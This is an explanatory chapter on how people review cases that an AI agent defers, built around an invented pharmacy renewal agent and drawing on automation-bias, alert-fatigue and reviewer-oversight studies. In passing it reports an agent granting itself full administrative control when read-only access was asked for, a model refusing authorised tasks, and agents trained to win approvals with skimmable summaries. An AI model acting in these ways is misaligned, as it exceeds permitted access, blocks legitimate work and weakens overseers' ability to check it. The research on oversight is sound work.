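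Both models give more weight in training to the cases that would cost more to get wrong.

Assigning the whole batch together matters because the best person for one case may be needed more on another. Suppose pharmacist A has a 95% chance of being right about a simple request and 90% about a complicated one, while pharmacist B has 90% and 60%, and each has time for one. Giving the simple request to A leaves the complicated one to B, for an expected 1.55 right decisions. Swapping the requests raises that to 1.80.

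Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank account applications modelled on real ones. A first model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided these among a classifier and nine synthetic analysts. A formula generated the analysts' mistakes, making some applications harder for them than others. Across six combinations of alert rate and error cost, DeCCaF reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average, apparently compared with a method that sends each case to the best analyst who still has room. It was clearly better in five of the six combinations, but in the sixth it did no better than assigning cases at random.

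No real analyst took part, so the 8.4% is weak evidence of what a pharmacy would gain. In the two settings where false alarms carried the smallest penalty, the second model couldn't predict which analysts would be right, and any advantage there probably came from choosing well which cases to leave to the classifier. Assigning cases in batches also makes urgent requests wait for the batch to fill. The best pharmacist may end up with all the hardest cases and appear less accurate than colleagues. Alves and colleagues suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, so that the service can compare people fairly and keep its estimates up to date.

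DeCCaF takes the amount of work as given. It can't help much when the queue suddenly triples.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo designed its cars to treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may still ask a remote worker to confirm that it should go. The car waits at the junction until it gets an answer.

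According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's transport regulator, lights began to fail around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and answers slowed down. Some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out that day, so most decisions went well. But the 829 cars that drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, including some in ordinary traffic. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. This doesn't show that the cars could safely have gone without asking for help, although Waymo notes that it can't always tell whether a stopped car needed the help it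 received.

The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. At least three cars obstructed emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Waymo was also slow to answer its hotline for emergency crews, so crews had trouble reporting stuck cars while Waymo was having trouble freeing them.

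Waymo says that it adopted the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. The difference in the larger one was the number of cars sending requests. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That level of staffing works only if few cars need help at once.

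The model of the pharmacist's queue in the table above also treats each arrival as independent of the others. In practice, insufficient evidence is often correlated across cases, because one failure can remove the same fact from hundreds of requests. Suppose the laboratory system goes down for a day and 300 requests that would normally have gone through lack a blood test. With the usual 120 deferrals, 420 cases reach a pharmacist who can clear 150 a day. The remaining 270 take another nine working days to clear, since there is room for only 30 extra cases a day, yet the backlog would hardly show in a monthly average.

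Each of those 300 deferrals would be right by the agent's rules, just as each Waymo car had a reason to ask, but it is a mistake to treat them as 300 separate questions when they are all the same one. Waymo addressed this problem by adding an alert for surges in requests about dead traffic lights and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. The company's director of product management told ABC7 News that cars that receive this information don't need to contact remote assistance at dark lights (*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026).

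### Signs of over-deferral

The deferral rate alone can't show whether an agent defers too much, since a high rate may simply reflect poor records. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, advise organisations to set a maximum workload for each reviewer and to track, among other things, how long cases have waited, how many approvals each reviewer gives per hour and how often reviewers override the system. In the pharmacy, these patterns would be worth investigating:

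| Pattern | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| Pharmacists approve nearly every deferred request unchanged | The threshold is too strict, or they have stopped looking closely |
| One condition accounts for most deferrals | A lookup is broken, or the condition seldom matters |
| The agent asks for approval it already has | The model is refusing authorised tasks, or the approval got lost between steps |
| The oldest case is older every day | Requests are arriving faster than pharmacists can clear them |
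| Patients phone the surgery instead | The wait is longer than they will accept |

The first pattern is the hardest to interpret because, at a threshold of 0.99, pharmacists should approve most of the requests they review. The agent sends them even requests that are 97% likely to be safe. To tell whether the threshold is too strict, the service has to compare the harm that reviews prevent with the burden they add, using cases that a second pharmacist has judged independently.

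### Remedies and their costs

A second check can clear many false alarms before they reach a person. Suppose it costs 0.2 per request and clears 80% of the 99 false alarms in the earlier example. If it also wrongly clears 2% of the dangerous requests, the total cost falls from 108 to about 68. If it wrongly clears 10% of them, the total cost rises to about 140. The check lowers the pharmacy's total cost only if it wrongly clears less than about 6.5% of the dangerous requests.

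Counting only the reviews saved can hide the dangerous requests that a screen wrongly clears. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), which puts a cheap screening step before a costlier language-model reviewer, shows that screening reduces review costs if it costs less than a full review multiplied by the share of cases it clears. The second check easily meets this condition even when it wrongly clears 10% of the dangerous requests. According to the paper, errors that the screen misses never reach the reviewer, so designers have to measure them separately.

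The agent can also cause fewer deferrals if it knows the rules in advance. An agent that knows metformin needs a recent kidney test can look for one before it drafts the renewal, rather than being stopped at the checkpoint. *SARC* argues that when a queue is saturated, halving escalations this way can do more than adding staff. In the pharmacy, the two have similar effects. With 142 cases a day, halving the arrivals cuts the average time from 56 minutes to about 6, and adding a second pharmacist cuts it to about 4. The better-informed agent is probably cheaper, but the checkpoint is still necessary because the agent can be wrong about which rules apply.

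Grouping questions reduces interruptions. The agent can finish all its checks and then send the patient one message with three questions, instead of three messages over a morning. For the laboratory failure, it can ask the pharmacist once what to do with all 300 requests, and the best answer may be to hold the ones that can wait and query the system again the next day. However, grouping delays the early questions until the later ones are ready. A wrong answer also affects the whole group, so the pharmacist should be able to see which patients it covers and remove some.

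A review budget limits the time people spend on deferred cases. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, caps reviewers' total time in each period, for example at 100 hours a week, and carries unfinished cases over to the next. This protects the depth of each review but doesn't limit the backlog, so the proposal also adjusts how much work it admits. It warns that a second queue can form wherever the excess work is sent. A pharmacy can't turn patients away to stay within a review budget, but it can take cases in order of who will run out of tablets first, tell patients how long they will wait, and call in a second pharmacist when the queue reaches a set length.

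Some cases need a safe fallback for when no reviewer is free. Under *SARC*, the system denies a purchase order of €50,000 or more if no manager answers within ten minutes. That is reasonable because someone can submit the order again. A taxi can stop safely only in the right place, because a car waiting in a junction blocks the road. During the power cut, Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park. For a patient who is about to run out of tablets, neither refusing nor waiting is safe. The pharmacists could approve a rule in advance that lets the agent issue a week's supply of certain low-risk medicines when a request has waited too long. Because they would have approved the rule, the system would not be treating their silence as consent. But some of those supplies will be wrong, and the rule can't cover opioids or blood thinners, because even a few days' supply of these can do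 serious harm.

Finally, the service can turn settled cases into rules. Suppose 20 of the 142 daily cases are requests for a moisturising cream with no pack size on the record, and the pharmacists always choose the standard tube. After 15 working days they will have decided about 300 such cases. If careful checks find that the standard tube was right every time, that supports an error rate below 1%, by the calculation used earlier for certifying a threshold. Letting the agent decide these cases would cut daily arrivals to 122 and the average time from 56 minutes to 16. However, a rule also makes the pharmacists' past practice permanent, including approvals they gave without looking. Each rule therefore needs an owner, an expiry date and a few randomly chosen cases that still go to a pharmacist.

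## Automation bias in the people who review

Deferring a case helps the patient only if the pharmacist judges it better than the agent could have. The threshold calculations assumed the pharmacist is never wrong. But by the time a case reaches the pharmacist, the agent has searched the records, chosen what to report and perhaps suggested an answer, all of which can sway the pharmacist's judgment. Automation bias is a person's tendency to rely on an automated system's suggestion, or on the lack of one, instead of their own judgment.

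### Following and missing

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by following a wrong suggestion despite available information that contradicts it. For example, the agent suggests a full renewal of metformin, and the pharmacist approves it even though the same screen shows a poor kidney result. A person makes an error of omission by missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the agent defers because the kidney test is old, and the pharmacist deals with the test but overlooks a new medicine that interacts with metformin.

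The distinction comes from aviation research. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events. Half had the computer's help, and knew that it could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

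The computer gave no prompt for six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for six others. Students who used the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without prompts, compared with 0.18 for students without it, and followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Yet they handled more events correctly overall (88.7 against 83.7) because the computer helped with the other 88. Measuring only average accuracy would have shown the improvement but not the new errors.

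### Why silence reassures

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, consider complacency, the usual explanation for errors of omission, too simple. They studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms and found that it could lead readers to miss cancers even when those readers said they distrusted it. The average effect hid this harm because the software reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased them for others.

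They suggest several ways this can happen. A reader may stop searching before looking at the whole image, or may demand a stronger sign of cancer before acting on an unmarked area. Readers may also treat the lack of a mark as evidence that the area is healthy, which the designers never intended. False marks make things worse because dismissing them takes time the reader could have spent searching.

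Some reliance on the agent is reasonable. Suppose 2% of renewal requests involve a dangerous interaction and the agent's check catches nine in ten of them. Only about 0.2% of the requests without a warning then have an interaction, so a busy pharmacist has good reason to spend the time elsewhere. But if the check failed to run, the pharmacist also sees no warning, and the chance of an interaction is still 2%.

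Deferral encourages this error because it divides the work into what the agent has flagged and what it hasn't. Within a deferred request, the unmet condition draws the reviewer's attention away from everything else. The error can also occur across requests, when a pharmacist who spot-checks automatic renewals expects them to be fine because the agent didn't flag them.

### Experiments with wrong advice

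In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

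| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group's accuracy fell by almost half when the AI's suggestion was wrong rather than right. The table doesn't show accuracy without AI, so each gap includes the benefit of right suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones.

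Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. With so few readers, the study gives only weak support for relying on senior staff to resist wrong advice.

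A reviewer who agrees with a wrong AI may have made the same mistake without it, because people and AI often get the same cases wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted diagnoses, and the pathologist gave the same wrong answer in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. The other 12 were right answers that became wrong with the AI, while 477 wrong answers became right. Counting all 93 agreements as automation bias would have given a total nearly eight times as high as the 12 cases in which a right answer became wrong.

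*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

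Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points. The second group's average includes three cases with sound advice. If scores on those cases were unaffected, scores on the cases with flawed advice fell by about 28 points.

Citations can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

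In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they judged that none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so harder questions may explain some of the difference. Still, a hospital letter attached to a wrong suggestion could easily have the same effect on a pharmacist.

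People may copy less in ordinary practice than these experiments suggest. In a real-world randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians with and without the chatbot's help. But the analysis tested for a general change in the notes, so it could have missed a few serious errors.

### What to show with a deferred case

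When an agent defers, it often has a best guess that fell short of the threshold. Designers have to decide whether to show the reviewer that guess, and whether to tell the reviewer that the agent deferred.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested both choices. They asked 198 people whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs that an AI had deferred, 20 for each combination of messages. The table shows how often people were right. The two approximate figures are calculated from averages in the paper.

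| | Not told that the AI deferred | Told that the AI deferred |
|---|---|---|
| AI's prediction hidden | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| AI's prediction shown | about 56% | about 59% |

Telling people that the AI had deferred improved their accuracy, perhaps because they expected a hard photograph and concentrated more. Also showing them the AI's prediction cancelled most of that gain. When people weren't told about the deferral, seeing a correct prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and seeing a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. Correct predictions helped less because people already tended to answer correctly on their own where the AI was right. At those rates, showing the prediction would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right on more than about 63% of deferred cases, and Bondi and colleagues had chosen the photographs so that it was right on exactly half.

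The renewal agent is different because its strict threshold makes it defer many safe requests. "Renew" would usually be the right suggestion for the borderline requests it defers, and showing it might improve the pharmacist's average accuracy. But the review is meant to find the few unsafe requests, and the suggestion makes the pharmacist more likely to approve them. The pharmacy should therefore hide the agent's guess, at least until the pharmacist has decided.

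A deferral message can also cause errors. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Three conditions can cause it, separately or together, and each needs its own treatment. The clinicians first handled three cases without AI, then six with an AI that scored each condition. A randomly chosen group saw every score. For the others, the system withheld its wrong scores and a few right ones, and displayed "the model defers to you".

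The table covers only the conditions on which the AI was wrong or deferred.

| | No AI | All scores shown | Doubtful scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores eliminated the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians missed needed treatments as often as when they saw the wrong scores. Before starting, they had all ticked a box confirming that the AI could defer on a condition whether or not it predicted that the patient had it. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some still read the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the displayed scores made the other conditions easier to think of. Clinicians always reviewed the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice may also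 have affected the comparison with those cases.

Most simulations of deferral, including several of the medical ones described earlier, assume that people decide a deferred case just as they would without AI. The two experiments show that the message can shift their decisions in either direction. Bondi and colleagues' volunteers had one question to answer about each photograph, whereas the clinicians saw an AI that deferred on one condition and gave scores for others. The pharmacist's escalation record resembles the clinicians' screen, since it reports some facts as settled and one as missing. It could guard against the same error with a few more lines:

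```
agent's view:    hidden until you record a decision
checked:         identity, prescription status, listed interactions
not checked:     side effects, medicines bought without a prescription
your task:       judge the whole request, not only the kidney test
```

This wording is untested, and the clinicians' results show a clear explanation may not be enough. The pharmacy would have to measure what its pharmacists miss with and without these lines.

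### Remedies and what they cost in time

Studies seldom report how long these remedies take, so most of the times here are estimates for the invented pharmacy. At 120 deferred cases a day, an extra 30 seconds per case adds an hour of work. It also cuts one pharmacist's capacity from 150 cases a day to about 129. In the queueing model used earlier, this lower capacity raises the average time a case spends waiting and under review from 15 minutes to about 52.

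In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend that reviewers record a decision before seeing the agent's view. This is meant to prevent anchoring, where an early suggestion pulls later judgment towards it. The German screening study timed its alerts the same way. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first, but they still gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where the AI was wrong. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show how many more right answers physicians would have given up in that case.

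This remedy adds little work for deferred cases, because the pharmacist has to reach a decision anyway. It takes extra time only if the pharmacist then sees the agent's view and it differs. If that happened in 12 cases a day and each took two more minutes, the extra work would take 24 minutes a day.

Asking reviewers to justify a decision is meant to make them feel accountable for it. In airline-style cockpit simulations with professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful.

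The pilots also tended to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. A written reason may therefore describe evidence that the reviewer never saw. Typing a reason might take 30 seconds, which would add up to an hour a day if the pharmacy required one for every deferred case. It makes more sense to ask for reasons only on high-risk drugs, and to have the pharmacist select the record that supports the decision, because code can check the selection.

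The agent could show the hospital letter and the test results but leave out its conclusion. Bondi and colleagues' results support hiding the conclusion, though their volunteers had only the photograph to judge from. Explaining the recommendation is a weaker remedy. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2023 randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

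Reading the evidence takes longer than reading a conclusion. If it took one more minute per case, the pharmacist would need eight hours for 120 cases and could not finish in a 7.5-hour day. The agent can save some of that time by linking to the relevant line of a letter, but its choice of line also steers the pharmacist's judgment, so the full letter should be one click away.

Skitka ran a second experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Students given the normal instructions followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong directions, while those taught about both kinds of error followed 2.59. The training made no difference to how many silent events they missed. Ordering students to verify every direction, adding the word "verify" to the display or giving them a partner did not significantly reduce either kind of error. The partners shared one screen and had arithmetic to do,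 so the result is weak evidence about two pharmacists who judge a case independently.

Training takes time once instead of on every case. A course as long as the one in the Pakistani trial would take each pharmacist 20 hours, enough to review 400 cases at three minutes each. People who took the trial's course still followed flawed advice, although the trial had no untrained group to show whether the course helped. A short briefing on both errors is probably worthwhile, but the pharmacy can't rely on it to prevent omissions. It is safer to prevent those by having code check every required fact than by asking people to be more vigilant.

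### Whether oversight wears away skill

Automation bias affects individual decisions, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that working with agents also makes people worse at overseeing them over time. They trace the idea to Bainbridge (1983), who described an "irony of automation". As a machine does more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, but still has to take over when the machine fails, which tends to be when the job is hardest.

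Mitchell and colleagues argue that when people use agents, they approve steps they once carried out, and so spend less time looking for evidence and questioning it. If developers then train the agent to win approvals, a tired reviewer's quick approvals can reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, making the next version harder to review carefully.

The evidence that using AI agents erodes people's ability to review work is suggestive. Experienced programmers who oversee coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. An early study measured weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But the shortcuts show that people are reviewing badly now, not that they have lost the ability to review well, and the essay study didn't test oversight. A direct test would measure the same people's unaided work before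 and after months of using an agent.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Jabbour and colleagues' study offers some support for adaptation. When the AI deferred, the share of needed treatments that clinicians missed was 2 percentage points higher than without AI among those who had used AI tools in their practice, and 13 points higher among those who had not. However, this comparison was exploratory, and the clinicians with AI experience were also older and more often physicians.

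The risk may be smaller in a pipeline that defers than in one where people only watch, because the pharmacist still decides 120 difficult requests a day and keeps practising on them. But the pharmacist may lose familiarity with ordinary requests, which helps in noticing that something is odd, and new staff may never acquire it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. At three minutes each, twenty ordinary requests would take a pharmacist an hour a day. The pharmacy could also use those decisions as the independent judgments it needs to check the agent's error rate.

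### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override or disregard its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the possible tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

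The Act does not require evidence that reviewers resist the bias, and Skitka's training experiment showed that awareness of it alone does little to prevent omissions. Mitchell and colleagues criticize such frameworks more broadly for listing what overseers must be able to do while barely addressing whether they realistically can.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 postpone it. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety assessment under other EU laws, including many medical devices. A renewal agent in the EU could fall under the later date if it counts as such a device, so its provider would need to settle that classification first.

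## Reviewer fatigue and approval by habit

Reviewer fatigue is a decline in a reviewer's accuracy as the number of reviewed cases grows. A pharmacist, for example, can miss a dangerous request even when the agent makes no recommendation. If the last hundred requests were fine, the next one probably is too, and the pharmacist may be tempted to approve it after a glance. Tiredness can cause this decline, but so can habit, which forms when nearly every case deserves approval and may persist after rest.

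### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic measured this before it made auto mode, the automated check on its coding agent's actions, the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. As they worked, they were prompted to approve or reject commands. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester chose. The table compares the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands. Anthropic published the totals and the figures of 800 and 6, and the other numbers are calculated from them.

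| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but auto mode's stayed level.

Designers often want a person as the final check, to catch what the software misses. Here the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or 5%. If their catches had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16, so the commands that auto mode missed were probably harder for people to catch too. Using both checks would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

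With more than a thousand testers, chance hardly affects the 13.6%, but the figure may not describe programmers at work. Mistakes in a test environment have no consequences for the tester, which could make people careless, although knowing about the evaluation could make them more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start.

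The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's earlier test, so it doesn't block everything. But Anthropic was studying its own product, and it published the comparison in the announcement of the new default. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is safer than asking people to approve actions all day, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run.

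Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

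### Plans and single permissions

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. A plan appears once, before the work starts, and describes what the agent intends to do in terms the user cares about. A permission prompt interrupts the work for approval of one command, whose purpose may be hard to see without the rest of the task.

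The gap between 39% and 3% suggests that people engage more with plans, but it doesn't show that they catch more errors. A user may reject a good plan because they have changed their mind about what they want. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands. And an agent can take a bad step while carrying out a sound plan. In one incident that Anthropic describes, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. A person who had approved the plan "set up billing access" would not have seen that choice.

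The pharmacist should see the drug, the evidence and the proposed renewal together and decide once on the whole request, instead of approving each lookup and message along the way. Code can then check that each step stays within what the pharmacist approved.

### Alerts that doctors override

Medicine has decades of experience with prompts that people dismiss. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn of an interaction or an allergy, and the doctor can accept or override the warning. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a review in which doctors overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* later reported that prescribers in two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts, with no recorded reason for 37.7%.

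Many of these overrides are right. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that only 7.3% of 382 alerts were clinically relevant, although the study covered drugs chosen because doctors often overrode their alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* notes that some doctors override an alert but still act on it, for instance by ordering an ECG. If overriding becomes automatic, though, doctors may also dismiss the rare important alert, and an override rate can't show how often that happens.

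To find out what makes clinicians stop responding, Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who typically received more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care and about 1,000 drug alerts a year. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year.

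The number of patients or visits made no difference to acceptance. Acceptance of new reminders also did not fall over the months, although only six reminders had enough data to test this. Clinicians seem to have reacted more to how many of the reminders were useless than to their own workload. However, the study compared clinicians' yearly totals, so it could not detect a clinician tiring over an afternoon. It also measured acceptance, and a clinician who accepts fewer useless reminders may be making better decisions.

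Repeated deferrals are a particular risk for a renewal service, because the same patients come back with the same prescriptions. Suppose a pharmacist decides in March that a patient can safely take two interacting drugs. If the agent defers the request for the same reason in April, May and June, the pharmacist learns that interaction warnings don't matter. In Ancker and colleagues' data, a clinician who had overridden a drug alert overrode its repeats 99.9% of the time. The pipeline should store the March decision with an expiry date, and ask again only when it expires or when the dose, drugs or patient's condition changes.

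### Rare errors

People also miss things more often when there is rarely anything to find. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

The effect can be far larger for individual kinds of target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A pharmacist who sees some dangerous request every day may still see a particular drug interaction only once in several years.

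Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists in a working clinic miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted scan. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session. They missed 12% of the cancers, whereas the group had missed 30% of the same cancers in the clinic. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed.

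Besides the difference in the number of cancers between the two settings, the radiologists knew that the second session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this knowledge is unlikely to explain the result, because the radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were no worse at telling a target from a distraction, but they needed more evidence before reporting a target. Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean that journals favored striking results and that the true effect is smaller. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the misses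 mainly to wandering attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

All of these tasks involved searching images. Reviewing a prescription takes a different skill, and a pharmacist with a list of facts to check may be less vulnerable to the effect. But if it carries over, a better agent makes the pharmacist's job harder. If 8% of the 120 requests deferred each day are dangerous, the pharmacist sees nine or ten, which is enough to stay suspicious. If the agent improves and the share drops to 1%, the pharmacist sees about one a day.

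### Adding the reviewer's misses to the threshold

The earlier threshold of 0.99 assumed that the pharmacist catches every unsafe request. Let h be the share that the pharmacist actually catches, and keep the earlier costs of 100 for a wrong renewal and 1 for a review. With p as before, the expected costs are:

- renew: 100 × (1 − p)
- defer: 1 + 100 × (1 − p) × (1 − h)

In general, the agent should defer only when the chance of an error, multiplied by the reviewer's chance of catching it and by the cost of the error, exceeds the cost of the review. With the pharmacy's costs, deferring costs less when 100 × (1 − p) × h is more than 1, so the agent should renew when p is above 1 − 1/(100h).

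| Reviewer | h | Renew above |
|---|---|---|
| Catches everything | 1 | 0.99 |
| Radiologists, when half the scans had cancer | 0.88 | 0.989 |
| Radiologists in the clinic | 0.70 | 0.986 |
| Anthropic's testers, on average | 0.136 | 0.93 |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 0.05 | 0.80 |

A reviewer who misses three errors in ten barely changes the threshold, so the formula matters mainly when reviewers catch very few errors. In the earlier example of 108 escalations, nine of them dangerous, perfect reviews prevented harm worth 900. At h = 0.136 they would prevent about 122, and below h = 0.12 the reviews would cost more than the harm they prevent.

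The calculation leaves out safe requests that the pharmacist wrongly refuses, and counting them would make deferral even less attractive. It also requires the share of the agent's own errors that the pharmacist catches. This may be lower than the share of errors the pharmacist catches in general, because people and AI often get the same cases wrong.

### Hold the action or repair the review

Read literally, the last row of the table tells a service with exhausted reviewers to renew any request that is more than 80% likely to be safe. That would be a terrible policy. Take a request for a blood thinner with p = 0.85, and suppose that holding it for a day costs the patient 2 units:

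| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Renew now | 15 |
| Defer to a reviewer who catches 5% of errors | 15.25 |
| Defer to a reviewer who catches 90% | 2.5 |
| Hold for a day, then defer to a reviewer who catches 90% | 4.5 |

Renewing has an expected loss a quarter of a unit lower than the first kind of review, but both options leave about 15 patients in 100 with an unsafe medicine. A review that worked would lower the loss by more than 12 units per request, many times what the review itself adds. The formula compares the two options at a fixed h, but the service can change h. The service may have caused the low value by sending too many safe requests to too few people.

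Evidence that reviewers approve by habit is a reason to hold serious actions until someone can review them properly. Like any escalated case, a held action needs a named reviewer and a deadline.

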